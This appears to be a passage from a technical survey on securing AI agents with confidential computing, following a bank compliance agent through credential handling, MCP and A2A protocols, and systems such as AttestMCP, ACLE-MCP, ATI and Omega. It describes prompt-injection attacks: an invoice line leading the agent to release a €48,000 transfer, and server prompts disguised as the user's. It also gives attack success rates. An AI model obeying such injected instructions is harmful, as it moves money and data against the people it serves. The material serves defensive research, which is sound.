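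Kaviani and colleagues tested Opal on synthetic personal data, using Intel TDX machines and NVIDIA B200 GPUs. It answered a query in 2.32 seconds and stored a new memory in 0.94 seconds. It was 13 percentage points more accurate than a search that used only embeddings, and its throughput was 29 times that of a secure baseline modelled on earlier designs. A major AI provider, which they do not name, has evaluated Opal and is considering its techniques for a service with millions of users.

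Opal was built for personal assistants, and some of its design choices would not suit a bank. It sizes its storage for roughly a year of data and lets items expire if nobody looks them up, although it keeps periodic summaries. A bank's compliance agent may need the exact wording of a case that nobody has opened for five years, so the bank would need a larger and slower store or a separate archive with its own protection.

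## Action: credentials and tool calls

A false entry in the compliance agent's memory does harm only when the agent acts on it. Suppose a compliance officer asks the agent to release frozen transfer 4470, worth €4,800, if the paperwork is in order. The agent reaches the payments system through an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents and turns the agents' tool calls into requests to another system. An outside software company runs this server for the bank.

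### From the model's output to the payments system

1. **The model writes the call.** The call is a short piece of text with the name of a tool, "release transfer", and the number 4470. On an ordinary rented machine, a cloud administrator can change the number in memory before the agent's software sends it.
2. **The agent's software adds the credential.** The administrator can copy it from memory, and a malicious program on the same machine may find it in a configuration file or a log.
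3. **The MCP server receives the call.** The server decrypts the call, so whoever controls the server can change the transfer number, and can also copy the credential if the server passes it on.
4. **The payments system checks the credential and releases the money.** The credential is valid whether or not someone has changed the number.
5. **The reply comes back through the MCP server.** A dishonest server can report that a transfer is still frozen when the money has gone. It can also put a prompt injection in the reply.

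A TEE around the agent keeps the cloud administrator out of the first two steps, but the MCP server needs its own protection.

A tool call's effect can also change without anyone altering the call. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, note that an MCP call names a tool but not the version of the program that will run it. They tested two releases of GitHub's MCP server with a request to create a code repository, without specifying whether it should be private. Version 1.4 made the repository private, and version 1.3 made it public. If the server's operator rolls back to the older version while a call is waiting for approval, the same call makes the repository public. When the model writes a call, Kim and Kang's defence records which versions may carry it out. In a test with six waiting calls, it completed the three that were still safe and blocked the three that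 would have made something public.

### Releasing the credential to attested software

Attackers already steal credentials from agents and their developers. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) lists attacks in which specially written branch names in a code repository made coding agents leak tokens. It also lists the Shai-Hulud worm, which stole developers' publishing tokens and used them to insert itself into the victims' software packages. The worm could use the stolen tokens because they worked from any machine.

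A key service can keep the payments credential off the agent's disk and release it only after remote attestation. Trustee, an open-source verifier that NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes, checks the evidence for both the CPU and the GPU. It then applies a policy that determines which software may receive which credential. By default, it refuses any client without valid evidence from a TEE.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has a key service that encrypts its reply with a public key from the attestation document, so only the enclave can read it. A customer can tie each key to an enclave's measurements, but also has to remove other ways to use that key. The default policy gives the customer's whole AWS account full access, so an employee could still be granted the right to decrypt the credential without an enclave. The bank would also be relying on Amazon to run the key service honestly, which it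 could avoid by running its own.

Even a credential stored inside the TEE should stay out of the model's context window. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) trace how a key pasted into a prompt spreads to the conversation history, logs, memory, generated code and error messages. In their design, the model picks a named connection, and a separate program adds the credential to the outgoing request. *CapSeal* (2026) and *Caging the Agents* (2026) divide the work similarly.

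Kenney and colleagues ran 16 checks on their own company's product. A call to GitHub succeeded, but the agent's code could not find the credential in its environment, its files or its own copy of the request. The credential did not reach any of the five other websites they contacted. These checks did not cover the vault's encryption or its separation of customers. On a rented machine, the program that holds the credential also needs to run in a TEE.

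The DPoP standard makes a stolen token useless on its own by tying it to a private key. The client has to prove with each request that it holds that key. If the agent generates the key inside its TEE and never exports it, a stolen token will not work elsewhere.

Protecting a credential from theft does not prevent a manipulated agent from using it. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) finds that moving a signing key into hardware prevents its theft but leaves a *confused deputy*, a program that someone tricks into misusing its legitimate authority. The keystore carries out any request that arrives through a valid session, whether or not the owner wanted it.

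### Three weaknesses in the MCP specification

*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) identifies three weaknesses in MCP's specification as of December 2024 that affect every program that follows it.

When a server connects, it declares which of MCP's functions it uses, and the agent's software has no way to check the declaration. A server that declares it only supplies documents can later use other functions.

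**Servers can send prompts that look like the user's.** A function called *sampling* lets a server send the agent's model a prompt, for example to summarise a file. The server may label this prompt as coming from the user. Maloyan and Namiot examined three applications (Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue), and none of them showed which prompts came from a server and which from the user.

Responses from all servers go into the same context window, so nothing separates one server from another. A weather server could return text that makes the agent call the payments server, and the specification does not forbid this.

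To measure the effect, Maloyan and Namiot ran 847 attack scenarios on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They adapted 312 scenarios from the InjecAgent benchmark and 398 from AgentDojo, and wrote 137 for MCP. For comparison, they connected equivalent tools to the models by direct function calls, with the same malicious text and prompting, and matched network delays. The last column of the table shows the results with AttestMCP, their proposed extension to MCP.

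| Attack | Success with direct calls | Success with MCP | Success with AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a retrieved document | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Instructions in a tool's answer | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| One server causing misuse of another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Sampling | Not applicable | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

The paper's main claim is that MCP makes attacks 23–41% more successful. These figures are percentage points, and the range omits the smallest increase in the table, 16.6 points for retrieved documents. The overall success rate doubled, but that comparison is uneven because sampling has no counterpart among direct calls. Maloyan's thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), leaves sampling out and gives averages of 26.4% for direct calls and 53.7% for MCP.

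The missing isolation plausibly explains the increase in attacks across servers. The increases in the first two rows are harder to explain, because the model reads the same malicious tool output in both set-ups, and Maloyan and Namiot do not identify why it follows that text more often under MCP. The models date from 2024, and newer ones resist injection much better, so the absolute rates are out of date.

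### What later versions of MCP changed

The 28 July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol addresses only part of this. It removes the opening exchange in which servers declared their functions (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Servers now declare them in response to a separate query, but still nobody verifies the response.

The new version deprecates sampling, so developers should not add it to new software, but existing uses will keep working for at least twelve months. A server can now send a prompt only by attaching it to its answer to a call from the agent, which narrows the attack but still allows it. The list includes no requirement to show users where such a prompt came from.

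The list has no rule for isolating servers from each other either. The new version may make isolation harder, because servers that need to keep state between calls now give the model a reference to pass back. The project's Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement describes the model's ability to carry these references between tools as an advantage, but an injection could make the model send a reference to the wrong server.

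The July version now requires the agent's software to keep credentials from different authorization servers separate and never reuse one with another server. This makes it harder for a fake authorization server to obtain a credential, but it does not address any of the three weaknesses.

### AttestMCP

AttestMCP gives each server a certificate listing the functions the server may use. Companies such as Anthropic or Cursor would issue the certificates after checking who runs the server. Each message carries a timestamp, a nonce and an authentication tag (an HMAC). The agent's software rejects a message if the tag is wrong, the nonce has appeared before or the timestamp is more than 30 seconds old. The software also labels sampling prompts with the server they came from, and asks the user before letting information from one server influence a call to another.

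These checks add a median of 8.3 milliseconds to a message, or 2.4 once the software has stored the result of the certificate check. According to Maloyan and Namiot, most of the attacks that still succeed use instructions in documents that the agent has good reason to read.

The result for attacks across servers should be treated with more caution. In a separate test of isolation, attackers succeeded in 31.7% of cases and agents completed 87.4% of their tasks when the software asked the user about each flow between servers. Blocking all such flows reduced these figures to 8.7% and 61.8%. AttestMCP asks the user by default, yet its reported success rate for these attacks is also 8.7%, and Maloyan and Namiot do not explain why it is not closer to 31.7%. They also assume that users read every request carefully, though they acknowledge that real users may click "Allow" out of habit.

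Forough and colleagues list AttestMCP as backed by a TEE, but the design in the original paper uses certificates and HMACs without protected hardware. "Attest" therefore has a weaker meaning here than in remote attestation. A certificate identifies a server and lists its permitted functions, but it does not show which code the server is running. An intruder who replaces the payments connector's code can keep using its certificate, and a cloud administrator who copies the HMAC key from ordinary memory can produce valid messages.

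### ACLE-MCP

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ACLE-MCP*, address the question of which code is running. Remote MCP servers commonly use OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access to a service by means of a token. A valid token shows that the agent may use the payments connector. It does not show that the connector is still running the software that the bank approved. ACLE-MCP therefore allows a protected call only if three conditions hold at the moment of execution:

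Allow ⇒ OAuthOK ∧ FreshWorkload ∧ WithinBounds

The token must be valid, a recent check must have approved the server's software, and the call must stay within limits fixed in advance. A *capability lease*, a signed permit for a particular call, ties these conditions together. For the release of transfer 4470, it would work as follows:

1. The agent's software describes the call's limits: this tool, transfer 4470, at most €4,800, and no other system involved except the payments system.
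2. A verifier *appraises* the connector, which means that it checks evidence about the software now running there. It signs the result with the time.
3. A lease issuer combines the limits, the appraisal and the agent's public key into a lease that soon expires. A high-risk call may get a lease that works only once.
4. The agent sends the call with its token, the lease and a *sender proof*, made with the private key that matches the lease. Someone who copies the lease cannot make this proof.
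5. An *Execution Gate* in front of the connector's code checks everything, and only then lets the code run.
6. For a call with serious consequences, the connector must also return a signed receipt that matches the request and the result.

The gate has to be separate from the connector's code, because ACLE-MCP assumes that an attacker may control that code. The guarantee fails if a request can reach the connector without passing through the gate.

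Ding and colleagues first tested the parts of the design with 190 attack attempts, including copied leases, replaced server software, outdated appraisals, calls outside the permitted limits, undeclared intermediaries and forged receipts. The complete system blocked all of them and allowed all 30 legitimate requests. Removing either sender proof or the check on the appraisal's age let 20 attacks through, and removing the appraisal itself let 30 through. In each case, the successful attacks were the kind the missing part was designed to stop. This confirms that each check works as intended, but provides little evidence about attacks the designers did not think of.

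When the gate accepted appraisals up to 50 milliseconds old, it blocked every attempt to swap the software between the appraisal and the call. With a limit of 500 milliseconds it blocked 60% of attempts, and with a limit of five seconds it blocked none. A bank that checked the connector only once a day would have almost no protection against a deliberate swap.

A second set of tests compared five systems on ordinary agent tasks, such as summarising files and commenting on software issues, and on six kinds of misuse: calling the wrong tool, running steps in the wrong order, inserting a step, reusing a permission, repeating or downgrading an operation, and changing a request's meaning while it was streaming. All five systems completed every ordinary task.

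| System | What it checks | Attacks blocked | Latency, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth only | The access token | 0% | 12.20 ms |
| Attestation on connection | The token, and the server's software once | 0% | 17.30 ms |
| Stateful policy | The tool, arguments and order of calls | 83% | 11.06 ms |
| Capability only | A short-lived permit for the request | 67% | 11.57 ms |
| ACLE-MCP | All the conditions described above | 100% | 15.34 ms |

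The policy without attestation stopped five of the six kinds of misuse and missed only the streaming attack. For most of these attacks, a bank would therefore gain more from precise rules about tool calls than from evidence about the server. It would need to appraise that evidence to protect against an operator who replaces the server's software.

ACLE-MCP added 3.14 milliseconds (25.7%) to the 95th-percentile latency of OAuth alone. This figure is rough because it comes from only 40 requests per system on a local simulation, and two systems that check more than OAuth were faster than OAuth. The main tests also simulated the appraisal and the sender proof. In a separate trial, the verifier accepted signed evidence from a software imitation of a security chip, which shows that the parts work together but not how long real hardware would take.

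### A valid signature on an unwanted call

Suppose the agent opens an invoice from the launderer while checking the paperwork for transfer 4470. A line in the invoice causes the model to release transfer 4471, worth €48,000, as well. The agent's TEE attests correctly because the approved software is running. The key service has released the real credential, and the software adds it to the call. The HMAC is correct because the agent's own software computed it.

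ACLE-MCP would probably let this call through too. The connector is genuine, its appraisal is fresh, and the lease covers transfer 4471 because the agent's software derives the lease's limits from the call the model has chosen. Ding and colleagues exclude prompt injection and bad planning from their threat model, so ACLE-MCP isn't meant to stop this kind of call. A bank that relied on the lease alone would probably have a detailed record of the theft but would not have prevented it.

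Maloyan's thesis describes a version of AttestMCP that handles this case with a permission table. The software fills in the table at the start of a session, before the agent reads anything from outside, and the model cannot change it. A call runs only if its tool is in the table and its arguments are among those allowed. The bank's table might look like this:

| Tool | Allowed arguments |
|---|---|
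| Freeze a transfer | Any transfer |
| Release a transfer | Only number 4470, up to €4,800 |
| Send an email | Only addresses inside the bank |

The call to release transfer 4471 has a valid signature, but the software refuses it because the number is not in the table. The signature still stops another server from forging a call in the agent's name, but it does not show whether the officer wanted the call or the launderer caused it.

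This protection depends on how much the officer decides in advance. If the officer had asked the agent to review all frozen transfers and release the clean ones, the table would have to include 4471, and the injected call would pass. The system in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* has the same limit. Its guarantee is firm when the owner names the target beforehand, but otherwise the system has to ask a person. The bank could let the agent release small transfers on its own and send larger ones to an officer. A launderer could then split €48,000 into many small transfers, so the bank would also need to limit the total the agent can release in a day.

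Many connections give agents far more authority than their tasks require. Kenney and colleagues scored the risk from such connections at 20 out of 25 without their vault and 15 with it, the highest remaining score of the eight threats they assessed. These scores are their own judgments, but the reasoning is sound because hiding a credential that can release any transfer does not reduce its permissions. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) limits this authority with short-lived tokens whose permissions can only shrink, and a program outside the model checks them before every call.

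A permission table on the agent's machine needs a TEE, like any other software defence there. The payments system can enforce the most important limits itself, even against a stolen credential. But it cannot check that a transfer is the one the officer named unless the officer's approval reaches it by a route the agent cannot alter.

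## Coordination: messages and delegation between agents

The compliance agent may release a transfer partly because of what another agent tells it. Suppose transfer 4470 is going to Marlin Trading. The compliance agent asks the search firm's agent whether the company appears in any court records or sanctions lists, and includes a token for reading the case file. The search agent runs in the firm's own cloud account, where the bank controls neither the machine nor the program.

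### Four attacks on the exchange

**Message poisoning** puts false or malicious content into a message that another agent will act on. For example, the launderer publishes a web page with hidden text, and the search agent reads it and reports that a court has cleared Marlin Trading. Such text can also contain instructions for each agent to copy it into later messages. *BlockA2A* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares this *prompt infection* to a computer virus.

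**Impersonation** means posing as another agent. The launderer sets up a server that claims to be the search agent and answers every question with "no records found".

**Replay** means resending a genuine old message. For example, the search agent truthfully reports in January that Marlin Trading has a clean record. In June, after a court has convicted the company, someone resends the report.

**Delegation abuse** means using delegated authority for something its owner did not approve. An intruder who has taken over the search agent might use the bank's token to read files on other customers.

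If both agents run in TEEs, attest each other and communicate over an encrypted channel tied to their attestation reports, these protections stop only part of each attack.

| Attack | What the attested channel stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Message poisoning | Changes that an outsider makes on the way | False content that the search agent read or wrote itself |
| Impersonation | A server running different software | A genuine copy of the approved software that the launderer runs |
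| Replay | An old message that an outsider inserts into the channel | An old report that the search agent takes from its own storage |
| Delegation abuse | Theft of the token on the way | Anything the token allows the search agent to do |

A measurement identifies software, not its operator, so if the launderer can obtain the search firm's program, a copy running in a genuine TEE will produce the expected measurement and pass the check. The bank also needs proof that the firm operates this particular agent, such as the firm's signature on the agent's key. The bank can catch old reports by numbering each request and requiring the report to state that number and the date of each search.

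An authenticated agent can still pass on false information, because its measurement does not depend on what it reads. The bank can reduce this risk by asking for evidence along with the conclusion. If a court signs its records digitally, the compliance agent's software can check the signature without trusting the search agent. Signatures cannot confirm a report that there are no records, because the search agent can leave one out. A second search firm might find the missing record, unless the same web page misleads both firms' agents.

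### What A2A specifies

Under the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an agent publishes an *Agent Card* that describes its skills, and other agents use the card to send it tasks. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that A2A's security guidance centres on HTTPS and OAuth, and that the cards contain whatever the agents declare about themselves. Forough and colleagues found no attestation in the protocol. Two agents can still attest each other when they connect, but their developers have to agree on how.

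Version 1.0.0 of A2A lets an agent pause a task and ask for authorization. The request travels back along the chain of agents until it reaches an agent or person who can decide. According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), the specification deliberately does not define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how anyone revokes it. If the search agent asked to open a paid court archive and the compliance officer approved, A2A would not define whether the approval covered one document or the whole archive, or whether it was still valid a year later. AGNTCY promotes its own identity software as part of the solution.

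### A chain of attestations

Suppose the search agent passes part of the job to a third agent that specialises in Cypriot court records. Call the compliance agent A, the search agent B and the court agent C. A attested B at time t₁, and B attested C at time t₂. Let Runs(X, m, t) mean that agent X was running software with measurement m in a genuine TEE at time t. Then:

A has verified Runs(B, m_B, t₁)

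B has verified Runs(C, m_C, t₂)

A has only B's claim about C and has not verified C itself. A can rely on that claim if the software behind m_B checks attestation reports correctly and passes on only what it finds, and if nobody had taken over B by time t₂.

The compliance officer is one step further back. The bank has attested A, so the same two conditions must also hold for A. If all the conditions hold, the officer may infer that a genuine TEE was running m_C at t₂, but not that C is still running that software, produced the answer or had permission to see the case file.

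B could instead forward C's attestation report so that A can check the chip's signature itself rather than trust B's check. But A has to supply the nonce, or it cannot tell how old the report is. C also has to sign its answer together with A's request, using a key bound to its attestation report. Otherwise B could pass on an answer from a different computer.

The bank needs four more claims before it can rely on C. In the table, S is the set of actions an agent may take, and τ is the maximum age the bank accepts for a check.

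| Claim | Condition | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation scope | Each agent passes on no more than it received: S_C ⊆ S_B ⊆ S_A | C reads files that the bank never meant to share |
| Freshness | The oldest check is recent enough: now − min(t₁, t₂) ≤ τ | Someone replaces C's software after the check |
| Revocation | Every key, software version and permission in the chain is still valid | C keeps working on the case after the bank has cut off B |
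| Authority to attest | The bank has authorised B to vouch for other agents | B brings in any agent it likes |

According to Forough and colleagues, nobody had proposed a complete method for combining such claims as of May 2026, and no TEE supports chained attestation by itself.

Even together, these claims would not prove that C did what the officer wanted. Suppose the officer asks about Marlin Trading and its directors, and B shortens this to "court records for Marlin Trading". C finds nothing under the company's name and misses a director's fraud conviction, even though all three agents run approved software and stay within their permissions.

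B could attach the officer's signed request to every subtask so C could see the original wording. But a subtask is supposed to differ from the full request, so comparing hashes cannot show whether B's version is faithful. A person or another model would have to judge that, and the launderer could try to fool the model.

### Proposals from 2026

Recent proposals deal mainly with identity and permissions, and less with combining hardware evidence. InterSAGE gives each agent an identity card with separate signatures for its developer, its code, its operator and the setting in which it runs. The card would expose the launderer's copy of the search software, because its operator would not be the expected one. Permissions can only shrink as they pass from the developer to the operator and then to the running agent. The signed credential sets the upper limit, so a badly written policy cannot raise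 it later. The paper describes a design and leaves proofs and performance tests to later work.

*AIP* (2026) takes a similar approach. Its tokens for individual calls combine an agent's identity, its narrowed permissions and a record of origin. *Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance* (Trujillo, 2026) specifies how to validate a *spawn chain*, the record of which agent created which. The document is an individual Internet-Draft that expires on 1 March 2027. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it carries no endorsement from the internet's standards body.

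Hardware could record part of the chain. *Sharing is caring* (2026) describes how a realm, Arm's term for a confidential virtual machine, can add measurements of events while it runs. If B ran in a realm, it could add a hash of C's attestation report, and B's next report to A would include that hash. B's software would still decide what to record, so A would have to trust it.

### Shared memory on Arm CCA

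Attested agents on the same server could exchange data through shared memory, but each page of a confidential virtual machine's memory is normally either private to that machine or visible to the hypervisor. Two such machines therefore have to encrypt everything they pass to each other. *CAEC* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2025) changes the firmware of Arm CCA so that realms, Arm's confidential virtual machines, can share pages the hypervisor cannot read. Kogias and Haddadi, two of the survey's three authors, also worked on CAEC.

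Suppose the bank runs its compliance agent in one realm and a document-reading agent in another. The firmware that keeps realms apart, the realm manager, would connect them as follows:

1. The compliance agent's realm marks part of its private memory for sharing. The hypervisor supplies the physical pages but cannot read them.
2. The owner of each realm attests the other realm. The report includes a unique identifier that the realm manager gave that realm when it started. A memory address would not be safe as an identifier, because the hypervisor could stop the approved realm and start a malicious one at the same address.
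3. The compliance agent's realm names the reader's identifier and grants it either read-only or read-write access.
4. The reader's realm reserves a region of the same size and names the compliance agent's identifier.
5. The realm manager checks that both sides have agreed, then makes the same physical pages available to both.

The compliance agent's realm can withdraw access at any time, and the reader cannot share the region with a third realm. The reader can still copy what it has already read. With write access, it could also change a document after the compliance agent had checked it, so read-only access is safer when the reader does not need to write.

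CAEC used 25 to 209 times fewer processor cycles than the baseline, in which the realms encrypted each message with OpenSSL and passed it through memory visible to the hypervisor. The reduction grew with the size of the message. Unencrypted messages passed through the same memory were as fast as CAEC, so the whole gain comes from avoiding encryption. It would make little difference for agents that exchange a few pages of text, because their models take seconds to answer.

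Sharing one copy of a model between realms is more useful. With the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, sharing cut total memory use from 5.2 to 3.5 gigabytes for two realms and from 7.8 to 4.3 gigabytes for three. Across four models, the saving ranged from 16.6 to 44.4%. Forough and colleagues give a range of 16.6 to 28.3%, which matches the results for only the two GPT-2 models. In a test with the smaller GPT-2 model, sharing did not slow down its answers.

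Abdollahi and colleagues had no commercial Arm CCA hardware, so they measured performance on an ordinary Arm board that imitated realms in software. The cycle counts may differ on real chips. They also checked that the design runs correctly on Arm's official simulator. The design adds 1,825 lines of code to the realm manager, about 6%, and every realm on the machine has to trust that code.

AMD's SEV-SNP cannot support the same design without new hardware. Forough and colleagues say this is because each virtual machine has its own encryption key, so a second machine would decrypt a shared page with the wrong key. Abdollahi and colleagues instead point to AMD's page-ownership table, which can record only one owner per page, and the processor blocks every other protected machine from using that page. On Arm CCA, firmware enforces the separation between realms, so a firmware update can relax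 it. Intel's TDX also enforces separation in software, and Abdollahi and colleagues see no hardware barrier there, although each shared region would need its own key.

While the bank's agent and the search firm's agent run in different data centres, they have to exchange messages instead of relying on shared memory. If a report turns out to be false, the bank will want to prove who sent it.

### BlockA2A's shared ledger

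BlockA2A keeps this evidence on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many parties so that no single party can rewrite it. Each agent registers an identifier and a hash of a document that lists its public key and permissions. When the search agent sends a signed report, the compliance agent looks up the hash on the ledger and checks that nobody has revoked the identifier. It then fetches the document, checks that it matches the hash, and checks the signature and permissions. The ledger also records each change in a task's status, such as "submitted" or "completed", and small programs on the ledger can withdraw an agent's permissions.

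Zou, Liu and colleagues mapped this design onto A2A and timed it on a local test blockchain, averaging ten runs. Verifying a signature took 13 milliseconds, recording a status change took 64, and revoking a permission took about 92. These times exclude the network delays that a ledger shared between companies would add.

The paper also claims to show empirically that BlockA2A stops attacks, but it supports this with arguments about each threat and no attack trials. Some of the arguments are weak. For example, BlockA2A is supposed to detect prompt injection by comparing a message's hash with the one on the ledger, but this only catches messages changed after their hashes were recorded. If the search agent copies the launderer's text into its report before recording the hash, the hashes will match and the check will miss the injection.

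The launderer could also learn of the investigation from a shared ledger. BlockA2A's task records contain the time and the identifiers of the participating agents, so anyone who can read the ledger might notice that the bank has started an investigation, even though the case file stays private.

A year later, InterSAGE, by largely the same team, dropped the blockchain because of its delays, fees and the need for every participant to share a ledger. Instead, each agent keeps a signed log in which every entry includes a hash of the previous one. The operating system's kernel protects the signing key, but on a rented machine the kernel itself would need a TEE.

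### Agent Trust Infrastructure

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) also uses no shared ledger. Each organisation issues certificates to its own agents, and partners exchange the public keys they need to check those certificates. The receiving organisation checks the sender's signature and certificate. Software outside the model then compares the agent's model, tools and system prompt with approved versions, applies fixed rules to every tool call and records permitted calls in a signed log.

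Nguyen and Husain simulated eight organisations in a single program, but the attacks involved only two. They ran 14 kinds of attack on five language models, with five wordings and three repetitions each. Five judge models decided whether each attack had failed. The table shows the percentage of attacks stopped as Nguyen and Husain added more checks.

| Attack | No defence | Identity and certificates | Plus attestation | Plus rules for tool calls |
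|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen or forged certificate | 53 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Replaced model | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Replayed transaction | 15 | 17 | 15 | 75 |
| Unauthorised delegation | 15 | 13 | 16 | 71 |
| Prompt injection | 51 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Collusion between agents | 31 | 23 | 29 | 32 |

Checking who sent a request and what software the agent was running did almost nothing to stop replay or delegation abuse. The improvement came from two rules, one that blocked a transaction from being processed twice and one that stopped one organisation's request from changing another's records. The first rule missed some replays because the models left out the transaction number. Results differed by 10 to 25 points even where no check applied, so the small changes in the table are probably noise.

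ATI raised the share of attacks stopped from 43% to 84%. For three of the attacks, Nguyen and Husain measured only some of the stages and inferred the rest. Among the 11 attacks they measured at every stage, the share stopped rose from 40% to 80%. Agents completed about as many harmless tasks with ATI as without it, and the checks took about 174 microseconds per request.

ATI's attestation does not use protected hardware. The simulation compares the values inside one program, and the released software relies on a report from the computer that hosts the agent. A cloud administrator who controls that computer could replace the model and still report the approved one. Running the reporting software in a TEE would address this, but Nguyen and Husain have not built or timed that version. The simulation also attests only the first agent that a request reaches, so it does not solve the chain problem.

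The log detects changes to its entries, but not the removal of the latest ones. Anyone with the organisation's signing key could also write a new history that passes every check. The bank and the search firm could make this harder without a blockchain by regularly exchanging the latest hash of their logs, which would give each of them evidence against a rewritten history. The bank should also keep the search agent's signed reports, because ATI's log stores only a hash of each tool call's inputs and does not yet record which agent delegated a task to which.

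## Omega: a complete agent runtime inside one confidential machine

The bank and the search firm could avoid some of these problems by running both agents inside the same confidential virtual machine (CVM), on a platform that each of them can attest. Omega, which Bodea and colleagues designed in December 2025, is one such platform. It runs many agents in one CVM, connects them to a shared model on a confidential GPU, stores their memory, checks their tool calls against rules and gives the user evidence of what ran. Bodea and colleagues built it on AMD SEV-SNP and an NVIDIA H100, but left out an important part, the hardware barrier between the agents and the software that supervises them.

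### The cost of one CVM per agent

If each agent runs in its own CVM, the processor encrypts their memory with different keys, and neither agent can reach the other's data. But a CVM took about 18 seconds to start in Omega's tests, compared with 6.5 seconds for an ordinary virtual machine.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Confidential Serverless Computing* (Sabanic, Misono and colleagues, 2025), explains the delay. Before any work begins, the processor has to generate a key and encrypt the machine's initial memory, the hardware and software have to measure what they load, and someone outside has to check the signed report. The paper's CVMs started in about 8.3 seconds, so the delay varies between set-ups.

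CVMs also use more memory. Sabanic and colleagues found that 500 CVMs running small cloud functions used about 168 gigabytes, while lightweight virtual machines needed about 8.5. An ordinary host can save memory by keeping one copy of a page that many machines share, but it can't do this with CVMs because the same page looks different when encrypted under each machine's key. The hardware also limits the number of CVMs, to about 500 on the server used in the study.

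These overheads hardly matter to a bank with one compliance agent that runs all day, but they would matter to a bank that started a new agent for every suspicious payment, or to a cloud company that hosted agents for thousands of customers.

### Three privilege levels

As *The Road to Trust* (2024) describes, AMD's processors can divide a single CVM into four Virtual Machine Privilege Levels (VMPLs), numbered from 0, the most privileged, to 3. The processor's page-ownership table also records which levels may read, write or execute each page. Software at a more privileged level can change the permissions of less privileged levels. Omega uses three of the four levels.

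| Level | What runs there | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| VMPL-0 | The trusted monitor | Sets the other levels' permissions and protects the measurements |
| VMPL-1 | The platform and the orchestrator | Start agents, pass messages, check rules and handle disks and networks |
| VMPL-2 | Agents and model services | Do the work, each in its own sandbox |

An agent's sandbox, which the designers call a *trustlet*, has its own memory, but the agent has to call the platform to use the network or the disk. The hypervisor carries out the switch from one level to another. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* that the processor encrypts the saved registers and blocks the hypervisor from writing to them. A hostile hypervisor can therefore prevent the switch, but it cannot rewrite the agent's registers during it.

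All the agents run at the same privilege level, so the platform uses page tables to separate them, much as an ordinary operating system separates its programs. If the search agent exploited a bug in the platform, it could read the compliance agent's case files, which running the agents in separate CVMs would prevent.

Such a bug is plausible because the prototype's platform is built on Linux. Sabanic and colleagues count about 3.2 million lines of code in the kernel of a typical guest. Every agent in Omega has to trust the platform. Hacher, Sabanic and colleagues' own system, also puts its programs in trustlets but keeps the guest operating system outside the trusted computing base.

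### The shared model and the agents' log

Omega runs the model in a service separate from the agents. This service holds the weights in its own sandbox and is the only program that uses the GPU for that model. Agents send it prompts through shared memory, and it batches requests from several agents to use the GPU efficiently. Each agent can have its own adapter on top of the shared model. With this design, the bank could let the search firm's agent use the bank's model without giving the firm a copy.

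Omega stores long-term memory in *AgentStore*, which keeps an append-only log for each application. An application here is a group of agents that one supervisor program sets up to work together. When an agent saves its state, the platform encrypts the entry, protects it against alteration and adds a number from a monotonic counter before writing it to the provider's disk. The platform checks the entry's integrity and counter number when the agent reads it back, so it should detect an administrator who restores an older copy of the disk. The designers rely on earlier work for the counter, and they report neither a rollback test nor any timings for AgentStore.

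The agents in an application share one log, so a false entry that one agent took from the launderer's letter could also mislead the others.

### Differential attestation

Suppose the compliance officer asks whether transfer 4470 is safe to release and wants proof that the approved agent and model produced the answer. Rehashing every component for each question would be slow, because a model's weights alone can fill many gigabytes. *Differential attestation* measures the large, unchanging components once, then measures only the new material for each request.

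1. **The machine boots.** The hardware measures the trusted monitor before the CVM starts. The monitor loads the firmware, and the firmware loads the platform. A virtual TPM, a software version of a security chip, records a hash of each. If a hash differs from the reference value stored in the monitor, the boot stops.
2. **The platform attests the GPU** and sets up an encrypted channel to it.
3. **The officer's software attests the platform.** It sends a nonce, and AMD's security processor signs a report. The report covers the monitor's measurement, the nonce, a hash of the GPU's report and a hash of a new public key. If everything is correct, the two sides agree on a key for encrypting later requests. Each user does this only once.
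4. **Omega loads the agent.** The first time anyone uses an application, Omega fetches its code, model, adapters and built-in policy from a registry. It hashes each of them and keeps the hashes in protected memory.
5. **The agent runs.** The officer's software sends the question, the officer's own policy and a fresh nonce.
6. **Omega returns the answer with evidence.** It hashes the question, the officer's policy and the answer, and combines these with the hashes from step 4.

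The evidence, E, therefore contains

E = (N, H(question), H(user policy), H(answer), M_agent, M_model, M_adapters, M_policy)

where N is the nonce and each M is a stored measurement. The officer's software compares the stored measurements with the approved versions and recomputes the other hashes from what it sent and received. If the operator tried to present a genuine answer about transfer 4471 as the answer about 4470, the hash of the question would be wrong. An old answer about 4470 would contain the wrong nonce.

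The officer can trace this evidence back to the hardware because the chip's signature covers the monitor, the monitor checks the platform, and the platform measures the agent and its answer. The designers timed each part and averaged the results over 100 runs.

| What Omega attests | When | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The platform | Once per user | 8.3 seconds |
| The model | Once, when Omega loads it | 15.6 seconds |
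| The agent | Once, when Omega loads it | 1.6 seconds |
| The input and output | Every request | About 0.2 seconds |

The first request therefore needs almost 26 seconds of attestation, longer than a CVM takes to boot. Later requests need only about 0.2 seconds if Omega keeps the earlier results.

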